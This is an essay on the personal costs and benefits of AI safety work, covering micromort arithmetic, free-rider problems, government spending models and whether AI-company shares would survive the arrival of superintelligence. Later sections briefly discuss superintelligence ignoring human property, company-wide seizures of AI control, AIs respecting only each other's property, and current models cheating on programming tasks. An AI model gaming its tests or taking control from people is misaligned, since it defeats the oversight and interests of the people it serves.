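A safety researcher can also take ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seat belt. The work competes with these precautions only when it takes time or money that would otherwise go towards staying healthy. But a demanding job could easily cancel its own benefit to the researcher. If years of lost sleep and long drives raised someone's chance of dying before AGI by 44 in a million, they would lose as much as they gained from averting 30 microdooms.

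The author judged both safety work and healthy living much better than accelerating AI, probably even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. This is easy to believe for healthy living, since a young adult who brought AGI forward by a year, without making it any more dangerous, would avoid only about 1,000 micromorts of ordinary risk. For safety work, the claim depends on age. A selfish 80-year-old who could safely bring AGI forward by a day would avoid about 137 micromorts, which would benefit them more than averting 30 microdooms, while a young adult would avoid fewer than 3 micromorts. Most people can't move the date by a day, though.

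Brain preservation, the goal of cryonics, is for people who die before AGI. The author treated it as an odd special case that depends on whether preservation works and whether anyone could later revive the person. Both are hard to judge, but preservation can beat safety work on selfish grounds even if the odds are poor. If someone has a 10% chance of dying before AGI, and the world then has the simulation's chances of surviving AGI and solving ageing, preservation needs about a 1 in 2,300 chance of working to match a 30-microdoom career, and about a 1 in 240 chance to match 286 microdooms. This comparison leaves out relatives' feelings and the price, which could be a good reason to refuse.

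Preservation is nearly useless in a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to look after the bodies or revive them. It could also fail in a smaller disaster that stopped coolant deliveries for a few months.

| Precaution | Could help with | Little help with |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy living | Ordinary illness, accidents and some epidemics | Extinction or an AI takeover |
| Brain preservation | Death before AGI, if revival becomes possible | Extinction, or a collapse that interrupts storage |
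| Moving somewhere remote or neutral | Nuclear war, or local failures of power and water | Extinction, or an epidemic that spreads everywhere |
| A stocked shelter | Epidemics, fallout or a long power cut | Extinction, or anything that outlasts the supplies |

Moving abroad could make a person much safer if AI helped start a nuclear war. On the earlier estimate of the risk to Britons, moving to Uruguay would remove about 15,000 micromorts over ten years if it cut the chance of dying in such a war from 50% to 10% (an invented figure). Most of that reduction is unrelated to AI. But if AI caused one in a hundred such wars, the move would remove about 150 micromorts of AI risk, over five times as many as the career that averts 30 microdooms. The person might also lose their job, their friends and access to a good hospital.

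The value of a shelter depends mainly on how deadly the disaster is. If there were a 10% chance of an epidemic that kills one person in fifty, a shelter that halved the danger would remove 1,000 micromorts. Even a perfect shelter would remove only about 12 for a person at average risk if the 10% chance were of a disaster that kills a million people worldwide. A shelter against infection also only helps someone who goes in early and stays, which means leaving work and school before it is clear that the danger is real.

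These precautions do little about extinction itself. Moving to a cabin or another country would not reduce a 4% chance (40,000 micromorts) of dying in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Safety work would reduce it, but by less than a thousandth over a career that averted 30 microdooms. A selfish person therefore gets the most safety for their effort from precautions against smaller dangers, even if extinction is the largest part of their risk.

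### Money, family and peace of mind

The gain in safety is small enough that ordinary features of a job can outweigh it. With 40 years at stake, a career that averts 30 microdooms adds about nine and a half hours to the worker's life expectancy. With 1,400 years at stake, averting 30 microdooms adds two weeks and averting 286 adds about 132 days. A career that made life 1% less enjoyable for 40 years would take away the equivalent of 146 days, which is more than any of these gains. A career that made life 1% more enjoyable over the same period would benefit the worker by the same amount, even if it averted no microdooms.

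Pay works the same way. Spread over 40 years, the $270 is less than $7 a year, and the $90,000 is only $2,250 a year. The relevant comparison is the difference in pay between the safety job and the person's next-best option. A machine-learning engineer who leaves a technology company for a small charity could lose more than $2,250 in the first month, while a philosophy graduate hired by an AI company might gain as much. Some jobs also include company shares, which could matter after the transition.

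Donors can make the comparison more directly. Suppose someone pays $150,000 to employ a researcher for one year of a ten-year career that averts 30 microdooms in all. The donation averts three microdooms, which gives the donor $27 worth of personal safety. If the career instead averts 286 microdooms and the donor has 1,400 years of life at stake, that figure rises to about $9,000. This is still only six cents for each dollar given, so a selfish donor would do better to keep the money.

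The contributor's relationships may suffer too. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko named this problem the "altruist's burden" in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*. He starts from the point that people pay the baker whose bread they eat, but someone who slightly reduces the danger to billions of strangers gets nothing back from them.

Several replies suggested that the size of the sacrifice matters. One recommended giving a tenth of one's income, which is significant but shouldn't leave the giver noticeably poorer. Roko agreed that small donations do little harm, and added that there would be no problem if people could devote only 5% of their spare mental energy to existential risk. This concession helps most donors but not full-time researchers, who can't limit their involvement that much.

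Others thought the trouble came from the cause being unusual. One commenter expected no difficulty for people who gave to charities that fight tuberculosis, because their friends would understand why. Another advised researchers to find a respectable university post, since nobody regards academics such as Judea Pearl or Daniel Kahneman as dangerously weird. These arguments have become stronger since 2010, because Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of large AI companies now discuss the danger in public, so a worried researcher can more easily explain the work to relatives. But respectability doesn't make up for absence, such as when a parent misses dinner every night.

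Some people in the 2009 thread had considered hiding their concern about existential risk. One participant argued that this would be rational if the concern led to ostracism and ostracism made the work harder. Another answered that partners, parents and close friends would eventually find out, and that the secrecy would damage their trust. That is probably right for someone who makes a career of the work, but a donor can give privately without deceiving anyone.

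Some contributors hide their names from the public. The 2023 simulation appeared under a pseudonym because many people its author trusted felt strongly that it shouldn't be posted under the author's real name. This shows that some people expected publicity to be harmful, but not that it would have been. Legal trouble and threats would be more serious. A $5,000 legal bill would be more than eighteen times the $270, and a threat that raised the contributor's risk of being killed by 27 in a million would cancel the gain in safety.

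Contributing can also make people feel better. Forum member multifoliaterose reported feeling better after giving away much more than usual. Roko, replying partly to that report, objected that people can get the same good feeling for less money by making a small donation and not thinking hard about where it goes. One reader of the exchange hadn't noticed any effect of giving on their own well-being, while another felt much happier after giving a beggar $20 instead of $1. A few anecdotes can't establish whether giving more makes people happier, and people who feel good about a large gift may be more likely to write about it.

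Friendship may be a more dependable benefit. The 2009 participant who enjoyed the company of other "risk-reducers" also thought that a capable person could make themselves substantially safer, which is hard to believe of almost anyone. To lower their own risk by one percentage point, someone with a 90% chance of dying if the catastrophe happened would have to avert about 11,000 microdooms, over four times the average for the top tenth in the Pareto model. Good colleagues, by contrast, could easily make life 1% better. The same participant warned that many people would leave the movement if membership came at a heavy personal loss.

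Thinking about catastrophe all day could also make someone miserable. When the young British man published his estimate in 2022, one reader was more worried about some young people in the effective altruism movement dying from suicide or risky behaviour over the next decade than from existential catastrophes. The reader suspected a link between poor mental health and a strong focus on death from such catastrophes, but called this only an intuition. The author shared the concern and said it had been his biggest hesitation about posting. Another reader found even an ordinary 5% chance of dying within thirty years frightening.

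The work is not the only cause of this distress. Many people worry about AI before they consider a career in it, and some of them would feel worse doing nothing. The relevant comparison is between how a person would feel in the job and how they would feel outside it, still reading the news. One commenter guessed that someone who felt the danger as vividly as a wartime general would care less about work-life balance. Neglecting that balance might help the cause for a while, but it would leave a selfish person worse off, because they lose more from a 1% drop in quality of life than they gain from averting 286 microdooms.

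Finally, a contributor may hear about a danger before the public does, which makes them safer only if they can act on it. A biosecurity researcher who learned of an outbreak two weeks early could stay at home or leave the city. If the researcher's risk from AI-assisted epidemics was 2,000 micromorts and good contacts removed 2% of it, their risk would fall by 40 micromorts, more than it would from averting 30 microdooms. The warning would not save them in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Anyone can learn much of what insiders believe about AI from published forecasts, so this advantage is largest for people whose work gives them private information about immediate threats.

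## Why safety is in everyone's interest but may not pay each person

A career that averts 30 microdooms reduces a young worker's own risk by an amount worth about $270. It is worth about as much to each of the other eight billion people alive, so its total value is around $2.2 trillion. That total applies the American value of a statistical life to everyone. Many countries use lower figures, but even at a tenth of the American value, the career would be worth $216 billion. On the lowest estimate of a worker's effect, 0.01 microdooms, the career is worth nine cents to the worker and about $700 million to the world.

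Because so many people benefit, a group much smaller than humanity could profit by paying for the work. If 10,000 people shared the $150,000 bill for averting three microdooms, each would pay $15 for $27 worth of safety, and everyone outside the group would get the same safety for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a subgroup has its own collective action problem. Each member would do better by letting the others pay. The group also can't punish outsiders by refusing to fund the work, because its own members would lose the protection too.

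### Large groups and single votes

The economist Mancur Olson showed that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008) explains that in a large group, people can free ride, and no individual's effort can secure the shared benefit. Selective incentives, which reward or penalize people depending on whether they contributed, can move them to act. For example, a trade union might offer cheap insurance only to its members.

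Salaries and good colleagues are selective incentives that can explain why a researcher takes a job in AI safety. But someone has to fund the salary, and a donor who pays $150,000 gets only $27 worth of safety in return. Most of the money therefore has to come from people who care about others, or from governments and companies with their own reasons to pay.

Voting has the same structure. To use invented figures, suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million citizens $1,000 better off. The voter's own expected gain is a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify the trip to the polling station, while the country's expected gain from that vote is $30,000. Millions of people vote anyway, so many of them must have reasons besides their own expected gain. But voting takes an hour, and people who vote out of a sense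 of duty may not change careers for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the free rider's reasoning as a dilemma. If there is too little of the good, one person's contribution won't make it enough, and if there is enough, that person can have it without contributing. This reasoning fits a bridge, which is useless until it is finished, but it fits AI safety less well because safety doesn't suddenly become adequate at some point. Each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom helps a little, so a free rider can't truthfully say that contributing would achieve nothing, only that almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

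### What a whole society should pay

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) how much a country should spend if it cares only about people alive today. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

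In the model, one representative person stands in for everybody. They divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and choose the division that gives the highest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing they get from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The chance of extinction is δ, which depends on spending:

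δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αNx))

Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and money can remove at most a fraction φ of it. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how well the money works. In the baseline, people face a 1% risk once, after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
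|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Also counting a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP a year. About a third of the runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

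These percentages, from the March 2025 draft, look much too high. Jones calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero in every other row that counts only people alive today.

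Safety spending is still worthwhile collectively if the risk is higher or the money reduces it more effectively. With a 10% risk, the low end of Dario Amodei's range, the corrected model gives 15.8% again. With a 1% risk, some spending is worthwhile if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the removable risk, instead of 50%. The first few billion dollars may well be that effective, since the field is still small, but nobody has measured it.

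Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised other doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). Lashkari compared the baseline estimate of nearly $14,000 per person with a quick estimate of $1,000. Most of the gap comes from how much each estimate assumes spending reduces the risk. Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% in the quick estimate and by about 0.28% in the baseline. Lashkari also thought the Covid comparison was loose, because Covid plainly killed people and the costs of fighting it were well defined. Experts' forecasts of AI risk may depend on how a survey words its questions. It is also hard to separate safety spending from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI advances.

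*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first circulated in 2025) models a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to accept AI that would fully automate the economy and raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but might kill everyone at once. With realistic caution about risk, the planner accepts only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) If extinction were certain to happen eventually, the planner would accept only if it were at least 196 years away.

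The 0.28% depends heavily on the assumption that wellbeing has a ceiling. The published results imply that people today are already 99.5% of the way there, so even unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, which can't justify much danger. If wellbeing instead increases with the logarithm of consumption, without a ceiling, the acceptable risk rises to 45%. Both figures leave out longer lives, the benefit that Bostrom's 97% depends on.

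Even without the ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that future grows so fast that the sacrifice puts people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, though the first few years would still be miserable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects more generally that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help them.

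The most practical calculation, in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They propose a ten-year American programme costing less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at a cautious $7 million each, and discounted heavily because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion.

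About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future generations are given no weight. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. However, the 0.1-point figure is their judgement, and AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the money, so someone could accept the calculation and still doubt that the AI part achieves much.

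### From the country back to one person

The programme would cost each American about $1,210 and give each about $1,960 worth of safety. But a person deciding whether to pay voluntarily faces these outcomes:

| | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | $750 better off | $1,210 worse off |
| You don't pay | $1,960 better off | No change |

Whatever the others do, you are $1,210 better off if you keep your money. Your payment buys some safety, but your share of it is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gets the $750. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that although a safer world is in many people's self-interest, few people have a self-interested reason to work for one.

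Jones calls his calculation selfish because it leaves out future generations, but it still covers the interests of a whole population, not just one person. The representative person in the model sets everyone's spending at once, which is why N appears in the formula. Someone acting alone in a country of 330 million can change only their own x. Even on the uncorrected figures, their first dollar would buy them about a millionth of a cent's worth of safety. The planner in Growiec and Prettner also controls everyone's money, so the planner's willingness to give up 87.5% of the world's consumption is no guide to how much one household should donate.

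Countries can face the same problem, but it is less severe for large ones. The United States would gain even if it paid for the $400 billion programme alone, and Iceland would then get the protection free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could still gain by sharing the cost.

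### When adding to the danger pays

By the same arithmetic, people can benefit personally from making AI more dangerous. Suppose an engineer's work at an AI company adds one microdoom. At $10 per micromort, the added risk costs the engineer about $9, while the worldwide toll is about 7,200 lives on average. If someone else would have done the work almost as well, the engineer adds even less risk but earns the same salary.

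Katja Grace gives two examples in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They believe such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care about this, but one case adds very little to the problem. To refuse the AI for their own safety, they would have to think using it raised their risk of death by about 990 micromorts.

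The other example is a developer who can release the largest model so far or try to cancel the project. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Cancelling would badly damage their career, so they may go ahead even though they care a great deal about humanity's future. They are more likely to go ahead if they expect a competitor to release a similar model anyway.

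A more powerful person bears more of the danger they create, but still a tiny share of it. Suppose a chief executive's decision raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and the executive values their own life at $1 billion. The decision costs them about $9 million in personal risk, which a founder's shares could easily cover. The rest of the world loses about 72 million lives on average.

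*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors' incentives. Each firm in the model is too small to affect the common risk, so its owner takes that risk as given and installs more AI until the cost of one more unit equals the extra dividends it will bring. Owners make the same choice whether or not they understand the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, doubt that incentives are the main explanation for the race to build it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book, they grant that an engineer might expect to die whatever they do and decide to enjoy a six- or seven-figure salary first. But they put more weight on optimism, on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, and on people who repeat the arguments without really feeling them. They note that bridge engineers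 generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe.

Their explanation is plausible and based partly on knowing many of the people involved. Whether it is correct affects which remedies would work. Higher taxes or lower pay could discourage an engineer who is motivated by money, but would do little to dissuade one who sincerely believes the project will turn out fine.

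### Taxes and pledges

A government can solve the problem in the table by making everyone pay. Each American then loses $1,210, gains $1,960, and can't do better by refusing. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. This would make the race more expensive and fund the public good. But a tax that covered the full harm would be enormous, because one microdoom is about 7,200 lives, or $72 billion at the American value of a life. No tax office could measure how many microdooms a particular chip causes, either.

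Charging firms for harm doesn't always mean they should invest more in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), safety spending makes each unit of output less harmful, but it also leads firms to produce more, and more output means more accidents. Which effect is larger depends on the firms' costs.

Regulation also does little to change the individual contributor's incentive, because somebody has to campaign for the tax, and a successful campaign is a public good too. If an advocate spends a year raising the chance of a $750 gain for every American by one percentage point, the country gains about $2.5 billion on average and the advocate gains $7.50. Shulman and Thornley hope that people willing to make sacrifices for others will take up the cause, since they think politicians and regulators have little incentive to do so.

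Another option is a conditional pledge, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do, so nobody risks being the only one who pays. If the pledge takes effect only when every American has signed, each signature is decisive and signing is worth $750, but a single refusal blocks the pledge for everyone. If only 90% of people need to sign, the pledge can survive some refusals, but one more signature will almost never decide whether it takes effect, so people are again tempted to let others sign.

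Conditional pledges therefore work best in small groups, where each member matters and the others can see who has kept their word. Five AI companies could agree to slow down, or a dozen governments could share the cost of a research programme. The leader of one of those companies might noticeably improve their own safety by signing. An ordinary donor is unlikely to find a group small enough for their signature to be decisive and rich enough to change the global risk.

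### Family, friends and strangers

Most people care about more lives than their own. If a worker values the lives of a partner and two children as highly as their own, the $270 becomes about $1,080. Ten friends who each count half as much bring it to $2,430. This is still far too little to justify, for example, a $100,000 pay cut. To justify that, the worker would have to value the equivalent of about 370 lives, including their own, as highly as their own.

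Even slight concern for strangers can make up the difference, because there are so many of them. If 30 microdooms is the right figure, then with eight billion people alive, the career is worth the $100,000 to anyone who cares about each stranger at least one twenty-millionth as much as about themselves. On the lowest estimate, 0.01 microdooms, the required concern rises to about one seven-thousandth, which many people who give to charity would still meet.

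Caring about a daughter gives a parent another reason to work on reducing the risk, but the work lowers the parent's own chance of dying by the same 27 micromorts with or without that reason.

### Your choice as evidence about other people's

The remaining argument is that people in similar positions tend to decide alike. If you read the arguments and join the field, that is a sign that others who have read them will join too. Suppose that learning of your own decision to join should lead you to expect 100 more recruits than if you had stayed out, and that each averts 30 microdooms. (This ignores diminishing returns.)

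Under causal decision theory, you judge an action by what it causes. Your joining doesn't cause the other 100 to join, so you should count only the 30 microdooms you avert yourself, worth $270 to you. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an action by the outcome you should expect given that you took it. If you joined, you would expect all 101 recruits to avert a total of 3,030 microdooms, worth about $27,000 to you. For that benefit to make up for $100,000 in lost pay, your choice would have to be evidence that about 370 people, including you, would join.

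The causal and evidential theories can give different answers about your own risk even when applied to the same facts. On both, joining gives you reason to think the world is safer than you would otherwise have thought. On the causal reading, most of that safety was there regardless of your choice, and you only learned of it by joining. The evidential reading counts joining as safer for you because your chance of dying is lower given that you join than given that you don't.

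An argument about smoking shows why many philosophers prefer the causal reading. *Making Sense of the Death Race* recounts how people used the statistician Ronald Fisher's work to suggest that a gene might cause both a taste for tobacco and lung cancer. If that had been true, quitting smoking might have been a hopeful sign about your genes, but it wouldn't have protected your lungs. A better example for evidentialists is two exact copies of one person, in separate rooms, who must each decide whether to help the other. Each can be sure that the other will make the same choice, and copies who reason evidentially both end up better off.

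Potential safety workers are much less alike than two copies. They differ in age, talent, money and family, and many have already made up their minds. You can also use surveys and past growth to estimate how many people will join, and your own decision is then one more data point among thousands. It might reasonably change your forecast by a few recruits, but hardly by 370. If you join because the field looks neglected, similar people may be joining for the same reason, in which case each of you will add less than you expected.

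Someone who accepts evidential decision theory could still count those few extra recruits as a reason to join. But whether the work makes the worker safer is a question about cause and effect, so the answer remains 27 micromorts no matter how many similar people sign up.

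## Whether wealth and position from AI work would last through the transition

Lower global risk protects people whether or not they helped reduce it. If the transition goes well, some who helped may also end up much richer than their neighbours, or closer to whoever is in charge. The most likely source of such an advantage is shares in AI companies, and many shareholders have done nothing for safety.

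The people who made AI safer and the people with a stake in AI companies only partly overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic may belong to both groups. A campaigner for a pause usually has no shares, and a donor to safety work has less money left to invest. A salesperson at the researcher's company may hold just as many shares, and so may an engineer whose work made AI more dangerous.

### What AI company staff own

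Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each stake. In October, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the value at $14 billion. The company went public on 18 November at $83 a share, which makes each stake worth about $20 billion.

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. If the founders keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion. Other employees have promised shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match them. Anthropic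 has also put about 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, which is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledges.

Employees, not only founders, can hold large stakes. When SpaceX went public this year, thousands of current and former employees became millionaires, including welders, and about 400 had stakes worth more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2026). They gained this wealth by joining the right company early, whatever their jobs were.

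An ordinary employee with $5 million in Anthropic shares also has very little control over the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the trust that is meant to hold the company to its public mission.

Some people have turned down this kind of wealth. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, wrote on LessWrong that he had declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was good for safety or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough, and he wanted to avoid becoming biased in its favour. The company is now worth about $1.5 trillion, so a $100,000 stake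 could have grown to about $150 million, less dilution from shares issued since. Dai says he has no regrets, partly because he struggles to find recipients he is confident would do more good than harm with the money.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did invest in that round. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money without him and that he can give more when he is richer. A critic replied that approval from people worried about safety had helped Anthropic attract its first staff, and that early investors therefore had more influence than later ones. Tallinn thought this plausible but unclear. From a purely selfish point of view, Tallinn made the better choice if property lasts through the transition. If it doesn't, Dai lost only what the money could have bought before then.

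Shares can also make a safety researcher less useful. Suppose a researcher with $10 million in company shares finds a flaw that should delay a new model, and the delay would lower the share price by 1%. Reporting the flaw would cost the researcher $100,000, about 370 times the $270 value of the personal safety they gain from a career that averts 30 microdooms. One person who left a charitable funder for Anthropic wrote that they were trying to stay financially comfortable with the shares losing value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader reasonably asked why they had accepted shares at all. A researcher who refuses shares can judge the company's models without that conflict.

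### The case that wealth lasts

In rich countries, between 20% and 40% of income goes to the owners of capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and software. Most of the rest is wages. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robots would raise the owners' share to 100%.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that tools need hands. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital today, each new machine earns less and wages go up. This has kept inequality in check. Once robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays valuable and nobody needs to pay a person to work. From then on, wealth grows roughly as

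wealth after t years = W × (1 + r × k)ᵗ

where W is what someone owns at the transition, r is the yearly return on investments and k is the fraction of that return they reinvest. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and particularly to those who save the most and invest for long-run growth.

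A person's savings rate can matter more than their starting wealth. At a 30% annual return, someone who reinvests nine-tenths of their returns would take about 41 years to overtake someone who started ten times richer but reinvests only two-thirds. A thrifty researcher could pass a free-spending founder if both lived long enough. Donations slow the growth of wealth just as spending does, so founders who keep their pledges to give money away would fall permanently behind any who don't.

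Early employees of AI companies have an advantage over ordinary savers because small private companies produce a lot of the fastest growth, and usually only their founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Forty-two percent of Americans own no shares of any kind. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could stabilise at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets all the income. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63.

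The writer Rudolf Laine imagines that such a society would, at best, resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can rise. People would be important because of what a relative did before AGI, and a child might boast of an uncle who was on the technical staff at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this passage in his early 2025 essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* and gives eight reasons to doubt the prediction.

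One threat to this wealth is taxation, which Alexander thinks is pretty likely. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs entrepreneurs may be less tolerant of billionaires who are immortal and no longer work. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution would become easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage anyone from working. They worry more about capital moving abroad. If investments return 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At a return of 100% a year, it takes one year. For a tax to work, most of the world's governments would therefore have to agree on it quickly.

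Alexander also doubts that people would need to already own AI shares to become rich. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in the first year, and everybody receives $50,000 from the state. Someone who invests half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all would have nothing extra. Over the following centuries, anyone who had lived through the transition and saved a little could become vastly richer than people born afterwards. This advantage would come mainly from being alive at the right time, so free riders would have it too.

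By January 2026 Alexander was making fun of this worry. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls rule by a few rich people a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes between annihilation and plenty for everyone. Even there, he says, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. The joke has a serious point, since a small fraction of a fortune that size could make everyone rich. But it relies on Amodei keeping his pledge, and people who fear a permanent underclass doubt that the rich will keep such promises once nobody can force them to.

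### The case against

A LessWrong essay from the same month argued that the idea of trading AI shares for galaxies comes from a lack of imagination. In its account, property depends on power. A title deed is an entry in a government database that has value because a state will defend it by force. The Spanish were able to take the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so shareholders could not make it respect their shares.

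The essay's second argument applies even if the AI is friendly. An AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. It might share everything equally, or even leave the people who had raced to build it with nothing.

This second argument matters more for a contributor's prospects. If a hostile AI takes everything, shareholders lose along with everyone else, and many of them die. But if shares were worthless even in a good outcome, most of the private advantage of having worked at an AI company would disappear.

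Alexander replied that nobody is trying to build the kind of AI the second argument describes. Companies train their models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users, obeying the law and deferring to some sort of corporate board. He expects governments to insist on a place in that chain of command once they understand how much it matters. If the training works, people will reach superintelligence with their existing institutions in place and too little time to replace them. Money could survive because nobody had taken the time to abolish it, and because the people in charge would mostly be rich.

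Some unconvinced readers pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, so the rules may not hold in far more capable models. Alexander answered that he was describing only worlds in which people survive, where some method of alignment must have worked. That's a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that the successful method will be the one companies use now.

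A harder objection to answer is that shareholders don't write the AI's specification, even if the AI obeys it. A commenter argued that control would pass to the executives and engineers who decide what the AI values, and that property would then survive only if they allowed it. Alexander's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has an ending in which a small oversight committee controls the AI, and one reader took this to mean that shareholders no longer mattered. Alexander replied that the committee includes government and business leaders, some of whom might be the largest shareholders, and that wealth still exists in that ending. This would protect a founder with a seat on the committee, but an employee with a few thousand shares would depend on the committee's goodwill.

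He also thinks a single executive would find it hard to seize control, because they would have to replace the people who train the AI with loyal but highly skilled substitutes, then spend months altering every important model without anyone telling the government. He noted that two or three successive safety teams at OpenAI had already criticised the chief executive, quit and founded competitors. A commenter replied that a whole company might do together what one person couldn't do alone. A company-wide takeover seems more plausible, and ordinary staff would have more to gain from it.

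### Would AIs protect human property?

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs could have their own reasons to leave human property alone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he proposes that sufficiently advanced AIs should be able to earn wages and own things. An AI with savings would then lose a great deal if the property system collapsed.

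He compares humans to Alaskans. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution and take it. They don't, partly because each would then wonder which state would be next. Fear of losing everything also stops people from working and investing. After the Bolsheviks confiscated Russia's land and factories, he says, industrial output fell by 80%.

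AIs might have a similar fear because newer models keep replacing older ones. Suppose there are three generations of AI, and only the newest is very productive. The oldest can see that it will soon be as unproductive as people. If AIs agree to rob those who no longer produce anything, every AI with savings can expect to be robbed in turn.

Filan wasn't sure the comparison works, because Alaskans are much like other Americans, while AIs may not identify with humans at all. AIs may also be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they might never become obsolete and would have no reason to fear the precedent. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can inspect and alter an AI's workings far more easily than a brain's.

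The argument is strongest if AIs can't safely respect some owners' property and not others', but humans and AIs are easy to tell apart. The LessWrong essay on galaxies also suggests that AIs could recognise each other's property but not people's. Assadi's proposal would have both benefits and drawbacks for AI shareholders. Under it, people could own the companies that make AIs but not the AIs themselves, and an AI that keeps its own wages earns less for the company. Land or data centres might be better investments.

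### The argument over *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of it, summarised it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, AI takes most office jobs in the 2030s, and a "citizen's dividend" replaces the lost income, rising from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The team moved its plan for dividing up the galaxies to an epilogue because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange.

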